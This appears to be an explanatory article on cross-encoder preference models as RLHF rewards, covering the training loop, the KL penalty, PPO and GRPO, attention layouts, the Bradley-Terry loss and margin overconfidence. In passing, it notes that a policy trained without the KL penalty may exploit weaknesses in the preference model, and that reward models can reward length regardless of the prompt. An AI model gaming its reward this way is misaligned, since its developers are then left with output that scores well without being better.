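# Cross-encoder preference models as rewards in reinforcement learning

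## Reinforcement learning from preferences and the place of the preference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' output. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the text it produces in response to a prompt is called a completion. In RLHF, people compare pairs of completions for the same prompt, and a second network, the preference model, learns from those comparisons to give any completion a numerical score. An algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its completions score higher. Many papers call the preference model a reward model, and *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) uses both names for the same function, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a real number.

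Most preference models process the prompt and the completion as a single sequence. A network that processes two texts this way is called a cross-encoder. The term comes from text matching and search, where the design had already proved accurate but slow.

### Why the score has to be learned

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how good an outcome was. For some tasks, a short program can supply it by comparing the answer to an arithmetic problem with the known answer, or by running code against its tests. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives two completions for a different kind of prompt, "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." The blunt completion opens with a flat reassurance, then tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm completion opens with sympathy,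 suggests doing one practice run now and choosing the one or two points the audience should remember, and then recommends rest.

Both completions are on topic and give sound advice. Most people would probably pick the warm one, though some would rather have the blunt one the night before a talk. There is no answer key for deciding which is better. A programmer could write a check for sympathetic words, but a language model trained on it would learn to write them whatever the prompt.

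Even when a question is factual, a program may not be able to check everything that makes an answer good. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check recent sources. The human judge preferred GPT-4's answer. A program with an up-to-date list of presidents could check the name, but it could not judge whether the reminder was worth the extra reading.

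In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observed that games come with a score but most real tasks do not, because the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the task done. They proposed learning the reward function from that person's feedback and using reinforcement learning to find the behaviour that earns the reward. Their proposal assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it.

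Leike and colleagues give one exception to the second assumption. Judging the answer to a yes-or-no question is about as hard as giving it, unless the user also asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. The presentation prompt fits the assumption well because choosing between the two completions takes a few seconds, while writing an ideal one takes much longer. Liu and colleagues add that for qualities such as tone, politeness or safety, there is seldom one correct response that a person could write for the model to copy.

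People don't assign the rewards directly, mainly because deep reinforcement learning needs so many samples that, as Leike and colleagues point out, feedback on every interaction is usually impractical. A preference model fitted once to a limited set of comparisons can score as many completions as the training run produces. However, the language model then trains against an imperfect estimate of what people prefer.

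### The training loop

The standard recipe has four steps.

1. Developers begin with a language model that can already answer questions, usually because they have trained it on example answers. This starting model writes two or more completions for each of many prompts.
2. People read completions for the same prompt side by side and mark the one they prefer. For the presentation prompt the record might be "warm over blunt" and nothing more, with no grade and no reason.
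3. Developers fit a preference model to these records so that it scores the preferred completion higher, normally with a loss derived from the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability.
4. The language model writes completions for further prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring completions more likely. This step repeats over many batches.

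Lambert reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training method became the template, used about 33,000 prompts to train the preference model and about 31,000 in the reinforcement-learning step.

In step 4, the language model being trained is the policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the completion. This setting is simpler than a game because the completion does not determine which prompt comes next, but harder because the reward usually arrives only once, at the end, so a single number has to represent the quality of what may be hundreds of tokens.

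The policy does not chase the score without restraint. Developers usually subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the starting model. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a completion, $r$ the reward, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The KL term is the average, over completions that the policy itself writes, of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Suppose the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a particular completion. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with $\beta = 0.05$ that completion incurs a charge of about 0.15. A larger $\beta$ keeps the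 policy closer to where it started.

Liu and colleagues explain that without the penalty, the policy may drift far from the starting model and exploit weaknesses in the preference model without improving. Lambert notes that developers who train reasoning models on program-checked answers now often switch the penalty off. An answer check is harder to exploit than a learned score, so this practice is weak evidence that training with a preference model can work without the penalty.

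A reward of 0.7 is good on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.4 and poor on one where it usually gets 0.9. Policy updates therefore use the advantage, which is a completion's reward minus the expected reward for that prompt. The update makes completions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The two best-known algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward.

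Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimates advantages using a critic, an additional network trained to predict the reward from each point in the completion. The critic is typically another copy of the language model. PPO also clips its updates. Once the probability of a token with a positive advantage has risen by a set fraction from its value when the policy generated the sample, raising it further does not improve the training objective. The same limit applies to lowering the probability of a token with a negative advantage.

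Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced by the Chinese company DeepSeek, has no critic. The policy generates a group of completions for the same prompt, and each completion's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four completions of the presentation prompt receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the advantages are roughly −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. GRPO also uses less memory than PPO, because PPO needs four networks (policy, frozen starting model, preference model and critic) and GRPO needs only the first three.

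### Where the name cross-encoder comes from

Text matching is the task of deciding which of several candidate texts goes best with a given text. *Poly-encoders* (Humeau, Shuster and colleagues, 2019) studies a version in which a model reads a conversation and picks the right next line from a list. The paper describes two common designs, both built on the transformer, a network in which each token's representation draws on other tokens through a mechanism called attention.

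A bi-encoder encodes the conversation and the candidate line separately, each into one vector, and scores the pair by the dot product of the two vectors. A cross-encoder joins the two texts into one sequence and runs a single transformer over it, so every word in each text can attend to every word in the other. A final linear layer reduces the result to a score.

In the presentation prompt, advice to rest is good for someone who is panicking but useless to someone who asked how to number slides. A bi-encoder has to compress that advice into a vector before combining it with any information about who asked, while a cross-encoder can compare each sentence of the completion with the prompt.

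Joint reading gave better results in the experiments of Humeau and colleagues, though not always by much. On ConvAI2, a dataset of small talk with 20 candidate lines per conversation, their cross-encoder picked the right line 84.8% of the time and their bi-encoder 81.7%. On DSTC7, a set of technical-support chats with 100 candidates, the figures were 67.4% and 66.8%. The comparison put the cross-encoder at some disadvantage, because it uses so much memory that each ConvAI2 training example came with only 19 wrong candidates, compared with 511 for the bi-encoder. The bi-encoder's accuracy rose with the number of wrong candidates used in training.

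Cross-encoders are slower than bi-encoders because they need a fresh pass for every pair, whereas a bi-encoder can store its candidate vectors and reuse them. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences takes a cross-encoder about 50 million passes. *Retrieval for Extremely Long Queries and Documents with RPRS* (2023) cites Reimers and Gurevych, who put the time at around 65 hours with a BERT cross-encoder and around 5 seconds with their bi-encoder.

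Search engineers settled on using a fast method to fetch a few dozen or a few hundred documents and a cross-encoder to reorder them. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) credits Nogueira and Cho with the first use of BERT for ranking, in 2019. The documentation of Sentence Transformers, a widely used software library, uses "cross-encoder" and "reranker" as synonyms. In its example, the query is how many people live in Berlin. Both passages are about Berlin, but the one that gives the city's population scores 8.61 and the one about its museums scores −4.32.

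A preference model works like a reranker, but it takes a prompt and a completion instead of a query and a passage, and it scores preference instead of relevance. Most of the reasons to use a bi-encoder don't apply in this setting. Storing vectors saves computation when the same candidates recur, but a policy in training keeps generating new completions, so only the prompt's vector would be worth storing. The number of pairs also stays modest, since scoring 512 completions takes 512 passes through the cross-encoder.

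### Two senses of the word

People use "cross-encoder" narrowly and broadly, and the two uses pick out different networks.

In the narrow sense, a cross-encoder is a bidirectional encoder that reads both texts at once. BERT, the original model in this family, was trained to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides, so every token can draw on what comes before and after it. Microsoft's DeBERTa and the more recent ModernBERT are descendants. Given a prompt and a completion, such a model builds its representation of each partly from the other.

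In the broad sense, a cross-encoder is any model that reads the prompt and the completion jointly and returns a score. This includes the usual preference model in current RLHF, which Lambert describes in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook, as a left-to-right language model with a scalar head, a small extra layer that turns the final internal state into one number. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) also calls the transformer decoder, which processes text left to right, a widely used architecture for preference models. Because the prompt comes first, its tokens cannot draw on the completion in a decoder, though the completion's tokens can draw on the prompt.

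The broad use of "cross-encoder" has good precedent. Humeau and colleagues applied the term to some older, non-transformer networks because they scored the two texts jointly, and Sentence Transformers also classes a left-to-right variant as a cross-encoder. RLHF papers rarely use the word, even for models that fit it. The discussion below covers both bidirectional encoders and left-to-right models with a scalar head, and specifies which kind each result concerns. A finding about one may not carry over to the other, since they process text differently and usually differ in size.

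In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from human comparisons of pairs of clips, fitting a reward predictor to the comparisons while the agents learned. In Lambert's account, the move to language models came in 2019 with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which already had the learned reward and the KL term. Work on summarization followed, then InstructGPT and ChatGPT in 2022. By 2023 small bidirectional preference models were also openly available, including one built on DeBERTa-v3 by OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to make an open chat assistant. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives that model's size as about 435 million parameters and also lists Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a decoder with 7 billion. Laboratories now often combine preference scores with rewards that a program computes.

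## How a cross-encoder turns a prompt and a completion into one score

### From two texts to one number

A cross-encoder preference model takes the prompt and completion as a single sequence of tokens. A tokenizer splits both texts into tokens, joins them and inserts marker tokens to show where each text ends. *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation* (Zang, 2025) gives the usual layout for a left-to-right model: a start marker, the prompt, an end marker, the completion and another end marker. BERT-style models put a classification marker at the front and a separator after each text.

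Each token enters the transformer as a vector, and at every layer the attention weights set how much that vector takes from each position. For every position the layer computes a query vector and a key vector, and then

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are the queries and keys and $d$ is their length. Row $i$ of $A$ sums to one, and a large entry in column $j$ means that position $i$ takes much of its update from position $j$.

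When the sequence contains a prompt and a completion, $A$ has four blocks. Two cover attention within each text, one covers completion tokens attending to the prompt, and one covers prompt tokens attending to the completion. A bidirectional cross-encoder has all four blocks. A left-to-right model lacks the block in which prompt tokens attend to the completion, and a bi-encoder lacks both blocks that connect the texts.

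After the last layer there is one vector per token. The preference model keeps one vector $h$ for the whole sequence and passes it through a linear layer, which multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y)=w\cdot h+b$$

Suppose $h$ had only four entries, with $w=(1.0,\ 0.5,\ 0.8,\ -1.0)$ and $b=0$. Suppose also that the warm completion produces $h=(0.5,\ -1.2,\ 2.0,\ 0.3)$ and the blunt one produces $h=(0.9,\ 0.2,\ 0.5,\ 1.1)$. The warm completion's raw score is then $0.5-0.6+1.6-0.3=1.2$, and the blunt one's is $0.9+0.1+0.4-1.1=0.3$. The margin is 0.9, and a different $b$ would not change it, because $b$ is added to both scores.

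Real vectors are much longer. In OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model, $h$ has 1,024 entries, so the final layer has about a thousand of the network's roughly 435 million weights. Almost all of the computation that distinguishes a good completion from a bad one therefore has to happen in the earlier layers, which produce $h$.

The sample code in OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* passes the question and answer to the tokenizer as a pair and prints the raw score. Other software may transform the score before returning it. SentenceTransformers' *CrossEncoder* reference page lists a sigmoid as the default for single-output models, which would turn the 1.2 above into 0.77.

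### Bidirectional encoders and left-to-right models

With left-to-right attention, the completion can't affect how the model represents the prompt, so "panicking" gets the same vector whether the completion comforts the user or lectures them. The model can still compare the two texts, but only while processing the completion. Zang describes left-to-right attention as preventing interaction with preceding tokens, but it prevents attention to later ones.

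The direction of attention also determines which vector can serve as $h$. In a left-to-right model, only the last token's vector can depend on the whole sequence. The start marker's vector depends only on the marker itself, so a score computed from it would be identical for every prompt and completion. In a bidirectional model, any position would work because every token's vector can depend on the whole sequence. BERT-style models usually use the classification marker at the front, sometimes with a small extra layer before the final one, and some designs average the vectors of all tokens instead.

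Finding the last token takes some care because software processes sequences in batches and adds padding to the shorter ones. Lambert's example code locates the last token by counting the real tokens in each sequence, which works only when the padding comes after the text. If the padding came first, the code would pick a token somewhere in the middle and return a plausible-looking number.

The one-way attention may do some harm. Zang trained a left-to-right preference model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. He divided each test sequence into ten equal parts and masked them one after another from the front. Accuracy held roughly steady until about 80% of the sequence was masked, then fell sharply. On pairs the model got wrong, attention jumped towards the end of the sequence, whereas it built up more evenly on pairs the model got right.

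The two sequences in a comparison share the same conversation and differ only in the final reply, so masking the front removes mostly text that cannot separate the completions on its own. This is a simpler explanation than causal attention, which Zang proposes. Running the same test on a bidirectional model would help decide between the two.

Zang's remedy gives some further evidence. He trained a left-to-right preference model to imitate the attention patterns of a bidirectional network that reads both completions together, then used it as the reward for PPO. GPT-4o compared the resulting policy with one trained on a standard preference model. On helpfulness prompts, the new policy won 37% of comparisons, tied 39% and lost 24%. This is an improvement, but the win rate can't show how much of it comes from attention in both directions and how much from attention between the competing completions,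 because the method adds both.

Input length often matters more in practice. BERT accepts 512 tokens and ModernBERT 8,192, while the limits of left-to-right models range from a few thousand tokens to more than a hundred thousand. SentenceTransformers' cross-encoder class truncates sequences that exceed the limit.

If the limit is 512 tokens and the input has a 200-token prompt, three marker tokens and a 600-token completion, the input is too long. If the software cuts from the end, only the first 309 tokens of the completion remain. Two completions that share those tokens get the same score, even if one reaches a sound conclusion and the other ends in nonsense. The policy update still applies the resulting advantage to all 600 tokens, so the last 291 are reinforced or discouraged regardless of what they contain.

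For a left-to-right model, cutting the input from the end also removes the end marker, so $h$ comes from a token in mid-sentence, where the model did not learn to produce a score. Cutting from the front keeps the ending but loses the start of the prompt, where the instructions often are.

### Joint reading compared with two separate vectors

If $u(x)$ is a bi-encoder's vector for the prompt and $v(y)$ its vector for a completion, the margin between two completions is

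$$u(x)\cdot\big(v(y_1)-v(y_2)\big)$$

This margin depends on the prompt, and a different $u(x)$ can reverse the ranking, but a detail missing from $v(y)$ cannot affect the margin. One of Zang's examples is a customer who asks why order #123 has not arrived. Suppose a completion apologises politely and gives the status of order #132. A cross-encoder can compare the digits directly. A bi-encoder can catch the error only if both vectors preserve the order number, along with every other detail that some prompt might make important.

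The advantage is easier to argue for than to measure. It was between 0.6 and 3.1 percentage points in the text-matching tests of Humeau and colleagues. In *LLM-Blender*, Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) ran a comparison closer to preference modelling. They collected answers from 11 open language models to a large set of instructions and used ChatGPT's comparisons to rank the answers to each of 5,000 test instructions. They then trained several scoring models to pick the best answer.

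SimCLS, a bi-encoder, picked answers with an average rank of 3.50, where lower is better, compared with 3.66 for SummaReranker, a cross-encoder. Over the full ranking, SummaReranker agreed slightly more with ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.40 for SimCLS. The models also had different training losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but it gives little support to the idea that reading the prompt and completion together is a large advantage by itself.

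In reinforcement learning, joint reading means processing more tokens, because the cross-encoder rereads the prompt with each completion. A training step with 32 prompts and 16 completions for each produces $32\times16=512$ pairs, so a cross-encoder needs 512 passes. A bi-encoder needs 544 shorter passes, one for each completion and one for each prompt. If each prompt has 200 tokens and each completion has 400, the cross-encoder processes $512\times600=307{,}200$ tokens and the bi-encoder processes $32\times200+512\times400=211{,}200$, not counting the markers.

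A left-to-right model can eliminate most of that difference. Its representation of the prompt doesn't depend on the completion, so software can compute it once and reuse it for all 16 completions, which brings the total back to 211,200 tokens. A bidirectional model has to process the prompt again for every pair.

SentenceTransformers' *Cross-Encoders* recommends cross-encoders when the pairs to be scored are known in advance. In a training step, the prompt-completion pairs are known once the policy has finished writing. The cross-encoder then scores each completion in one pass, whereas the policy needed one pass per token to write it.

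### Three kinds of input

A cross-encoder is a network that reads texts together, but the term doesn't specify which texts. Three arrangements are common, and their scores mean different things.

The standard preference model takes a prompt $x$ and a completion $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The score depends only on these two inputs, so the model can score a completion that no one has compared with another.

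Some cross-encoders take a reference answer and a completion as input and estimate how well the two match. BLEURT, a learned measure of text quality, works this way, as does PrefBERT, a small encoder used as a reward in GRPO training. The method needs a reference answer for every prompt, and it can penalise a good completion for differing from the reference. If the reference for the presentation prompt is the warm completion, a suggestion to rehearse with a friend might score badly even though it is good advice.

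For each instruction, Jiang and colleagues selected the answer closest to the reference according to BARTScore, a measure based on a language model's probabilities. ChatGPT then compared the answers with the references available to it. Even so, the selected answers had an average rank of 3.69, only slightly better than the 3.90 from always using Open Assistant, the best single model.

Jiang and colleagues built PairRanker, a cross-encoder that reads a prompt and two completions together, and released a version as PairRM. The input is the prompt followed by both completions, with a separate marker for each of the three. To score each completion, the network combines the vector at the prompt's marker with the vector at that completion's marker. The difference between the two scores gives the strength of the preference for one completion over the other.

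Jiang and colleagues found that comparing candidates directly worked best in their experiments. PairRanker's picks had an average rank of 3.20, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.47 with ChatGPT's. They argue that when all the candidates come from capable models, the differences are too subtle for a model that scores each one alone to detect.

However, PairRanker does not give a reward for a single completion, because each score depends on the opponent. The warm completion might beat the blunt one by 2.0 and lose to a better one by 0.5, and neither number measures its quality alone. The comparisons may not be consistent with any set of individual scores, since the model can rank A over B, B over C and C over A. The result may also depend on the order of the two completions, so Jiang and colleagues shuffle them during training.

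A developer can turn comparisons into rewards by comparing every completion with one fixed reference completion, or by comparing all the completions in a group and adding up the results. Jiang and colleagues found that adding up the score differences over all pairs, in both orders, gave the best ranking. Such a sum suits GRPO reasonably well because GRPO only uses differences within a group, but the best completion in a bad group still gets a high value.

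The sum also takes much more compute. A group of 16 has $16\times15=240$ ordered pairs, so the training step above would need 7,680 passes instead of 512. Each pass would contain two completions, or about 1,000 tokens, for a total of 7.68 million tokens, 25 times as many as scoring each completion separately. Jiang and colleagues also describe a procedure that needs fewer passes because it keeps a current winner and compares it with each remaining candidate in turn. It finds a best completion but gives no scores for the others.

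### How much of the score depends on the prompt

The case for joint reading assumes that a preference model uses the prompt. A cross-encoder can do so, but its training may not require it. In most preference datasets, each pair of completions appears with only one prompt, so a model can learn to rank the pairs correctly from the completions alone. OpenAssistant's model may be an example. It ranks 99.88% of test pairs correctly on one synthetic dataset, compared with 69.25% on Anthropic's human comparisons, and OpenAssistant suspects that some surface pattern in the synthetic completions reveals which one is preferred.

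Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, tried to separate the two influences. They studied left-to-right models with a scalar head, and began with the observation that the margins of one such 8-billion-parameter model stayed centred near their original values when they substituted random prompts. They then split the margin $\Delta r$ into two parts:

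$$\Delta r=\Delta r_1+\Delta r_2$$

The prompt-free part, $\Delta r_2$, depends only on the two completions. It is the model's preference between them when the prompt is unknown. The prompt-related part, $\Delta r_1$, is what knowing the prompt adds to that preference.

An obvious way to get the prompt-free part would be to average each completion's score over many prompts and compare the averages. Mao and colleagues show why this fails. Suppose $y_1$ scores a million on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while $y_2$ scores 0 on that one prompt and 1 on the rest. The averages are 1,000 and 0.999, although $y_2$ wins 99.9% of the time. They therefore work with preference probabilities, where no single prompt can count for more than one, and define $\Delta r_2$ as the number that satisfies

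$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x',y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2\big)\Big]=\tfrac12$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\Delta r(x',y_1,y_2)$ is the margin under the prompt $x'$, and $x'$ ranges over prompts, weighted by how likely each is to have led to these two completions. The left side falls as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search can find $\Delta r_2$ without training another model.

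If the margins under three equally likely prompts are 3, 2 and 1, then $\Delta r_2=2$. For the prompt with margin 3, two of the three points come from the completions alone and one comes from the prompt. If the margins are 2, 0 and −2, then $\Delta r_2=0$ and the whole preference depends on the prompt.

The weights usually have to be assumed, because for most public datasets nobody knows how likely each prompt was to produce the completions. Mao and colleagues give the true prompt a fixed weight and divide the remainder equally among the others. If the true prompt gets all the weight, the equation makes the entire margin prompt-free. The measured share therefore depends partly on the chosen weight, and the method is better at finding pairs with an unusually large prompt-free part than at measuring what percentage of a score comes from the prompt.

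During training, Mao and colleagues update the preference model on pairs with a small prompt-free margin and put the others back for later. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, a set of completion pairs with a known better answer, where random guessing is right 50% of the time.

Their most direct test of whether a model uses the prompt starts from SHP, a dataset of human preferences. They added an instruction to some prompts, asking for either the shortest or the longest possible answer, and reversed the label so that the previously rejected completion became the preferred one. A model that takes the instruction into account can learn both the original and the reversed preferences, while the labels are contradictory for a model that uses only the completions.

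| Training of a 1-billion-parameter model | RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 52.0 |
| Original and reversed pairs, ordinary training | 46.4 |
| Original and reversed pairs, Mao and colleagues' method | 51.6 |

Ordinary training lost 5.6 points, and the model came to score the originally rejected completions higher regardless of the prompt. The new method recovered most of those points, but mainly by favouring the original pairs during training rather than by teaching the model to follow the added instruction. All three averages are also close to chance, so the experiment is better evidence of how easily the shortcut arises than of how good any of these models are.

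The results with larger models are stronger. On 300,000 pairs from a public collection, the method raised the RewardBench accuracy of preference models built on Llama-3-8B from 72% to 82%, and on Mistral-7B from 66% to 75%. Both versions of each model had the same architecture and drew on the same data, so the ordinarily trained versions had evidently failed to learn something that the comparisons contained. It is less certain that they had failed to learn attention to the prompt, because choosing which pairs to train on can help for other reasons.

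*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics, using models that estimate whether a solution is correct rather than which one people would prefer. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a scoring model chose one. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 64.4% without this selection, 66.5% with it, and 66.1% when the scoring model received the solutions without the questions. About four fifths of the improvement therefore remained without the questions, perhaps because a worked solution usually repeats the important numbers.

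However, replacing the question with a different one, or changing its numbers, altered the scores more than deleting it did. These models evidently process the question and respond when it conflicts with the solution. Mao and colleagues' finding about substituted prompts is partly compatible with this, because they measured margins, and a wrong prompt can lower both completions' scores equally without changing the margin. That can't be the whole explanation, since Xu and colleagues found that swapped questions also changed the ranking of the solutions.

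A large prompt-free part can be reasonable, because clear, accurate and polite writing is better than its opposite for almost any prompt, and two completions from a competent model are usually both on topic. It becomes a problem when the preference model has learned to favour something that is only sometimes good, such as length. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes anything the prompt contributes equally to all 16 completions. A preference for longer answers remains after the subtraction and pushes the policy towards longer answers on every prompt.

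## Training the model on human comparisons

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The comparisons contain no scores, so training needs a rule that connects scores to preferences. Nearly all preference models use the rule that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

In that rule, each item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength. A network's raw score can be negative, so, as Lambert explains, the usual form takes $e^{r}$ as the strength. The probability that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

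$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the logistic function. Training looks for the weights that make the recorded preferences most probable, which is the same as minimising the average of

$$L=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad m=r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred completion, $y_l$ is the rejected one and $m$ is the margin.

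Suppose the preferred completion has a raw score of 1.2 and the rejected one has 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the preference probability is $1/(1+e^{-0.8})=0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69=0.37$. If the person had chosen the other completion, the margin would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{dL}{dm}=-(1-\sigma(m))$$

In the example the gradient is −0.31, so a training step pushes the preferred score up and the rejected score down equally strongly. For the reversed pair, the gradient has a magnitude of 0.69. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore influence training more than pairs it ranks correctly.

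In the final layer, where $r=w\cdot h+b$, the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-(1-\sigma(m))\,(h_w-h_l),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}=0$$

With $h$ fixed, this is logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out. In practice, the gradient also updates the transformer, which changes $h$. The constant $b$ gets no gradient, so the comparisons never change its initial value.

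### What the rule assumes about people

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives conditions under which the rule would be correct. It assumes that each completion has one true value for its prompt, and that each annotator perceives this value plus a personal bias and picks whichever completion seems better. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two completions follows a logistic distribution, the choice probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A normal distribution would give a slightly different curve, which Thurstone proposed in 1927.

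These conditions treat disagreement as noise around a shared value. Suppose 70% of people firmly prefer the warm reply to the panicking presenter and 30% firmly prefer the blunt one. The best margin is $\log(0.7/0.3)=0.85$, the same as if each person chose the warm reply 70% of the time. A single score can't distinguish these two populations, and a policy trained on it will learn to use the warm style with everyone.

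Preference data are also very sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast them with data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the outputs of rival language models. It had 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 per model. In a typical preference dataset, each completion appears in one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a separate value for every completion. The method works only because the network generalises from similar texts. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and some smoothness conditions, a small network that takes fixed text representations as input will recover the true values up to an additive constant.

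### Why the score has no fixed zero

That constant matters. Add any amount $c(x)$ that depends only on the prompt to both scores, and the margin becomes

$$\big(r(x,y_w)+c(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_l)+c(x)\big)=m$$

The loss is 0.37 whether the two scores are 1.2 and 0.4, 101.2 and 100.4, or −3.8 and −4.6. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition that shifting the scores by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. The network uses the same weights for all prompts, which probably keeps these shifts from varying wildly, but the loss does not determine them.

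EvalForge's *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, one individual's account of training a small preference model, includes an example in which the model scores two answers to a question about what causes the seasons. A correct answer about the tilt of the Earth's axis scores −1.09, and a wrong one about distance from the Sun scores −2.31. Only the margin of 1.22 between the scores is meaningful, so the negative sign on the correct answer can be ignored.

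A completion that scores 2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1 on another, because the scores can be offset by a different amount for each prompt. A developer can't use one cut-off for all prompts, or treat an average over a dataset as a measure of quality, without correcting for this offset. GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average score. Subtracting the score of a reference completion also removes it. Both methods measure a completion only against particular alternatives, which may all be poor.

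Comparisons across prompts would constrain the offsets relative to each other, because $c(x_1)-c(x_2)$ does not cancel. Sun and colleagues tested such comparisons using best-of-N sampling, in which a language model generates N completions and the preference model selects the highest-scoring one. Training on cross-prompt pairs led to better selections, especially when the completions for each prompt were similar. However, the comparisons were supplied by an existing scoring model, which had already assigned a score to every completion. Human annotators would find some of these comparisons harder, such as judging whether a good sonnet is better than a good answer about tax.

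### Why margins keep growing

The loss never reaches zero. It continues to fall as the margin rises, even when the ranking has long been right.

| Margin | Preference probability | Loss | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Once a model ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of scores minimizes the loss. As training widens the gaps between scores, the gradient shrinks, which slows the widening but does not reverse it.

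Disagreement in the data could limit the margins. If 100 people had voted on a pair and split 70 to 30, the loss would be lowest at a margin of 0.85, because a larger margin would raise the loss on the 30 votes by more than it lowered it on the 70. But most datasets have only one vote per pair, which doesn't indicate how many other people would agree. Then only similar pairs with opposite labels can limit the margins, and only while the network treats those pairs as similar. A large network trained on the same pairs several times can fit each pair individually and give them all wide margins.

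The result is overconfidence even on new pairs from the same source as the training data. Suppose a model ranks 70% of held-out pairs correctly and its confidence is always 0.95. Its average loss is $0.7\times0.051+0.3\times3.00=0.93$, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning a probability of 0.5 to every pair. With the same rankings and a confidence of 0.70, the loss would be 0.61. Developers who look only at accuracy won't notice the problem, because accuracy depends on the sign of the margin and not its size.

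Large margins are also hard to estimate. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are nearly equal, but the corresponding margins are 4.6 and 6.9. Sun and colleagues give an error bound for score differences that grows as the preference probability approaches 0 or 1, and they conclude that comparisons should be between completions of similar quality.

### Keeping the margins in check

The most common precaution is to train for one epoch, a single pass through the data, so that the network never trains on the same pair twice. The EvalForge developer did this, and the margins on held-out pairs were still too large, but only by about 17%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, question whether one epoch is always best. They trained preference models from many combinations of starting model and data, and eight of the 18 best had trained for two epochs. The extra epoch did not necessarily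 harm the policies later trained with these models. But they judged the models by accuracy and by the resulting policies, and both can improve while the models' confidence becomes less reliable.

Label smoothing replaces the certain label with a slightly uncertain one. With a smoothing amount $\varepsilon$, the loss is

$$L=-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

The label-smoothed loss has zero gradient when $\sigma(m)=1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, the best margin is $\log(0.95/0.05)=2.94$, and training pushes larger margins back down. The loss gives every pair the same target, which is a weakness because people would all agree on some pairs and split evenly on others. When several people have voted on a pair, their vote share is a better label.

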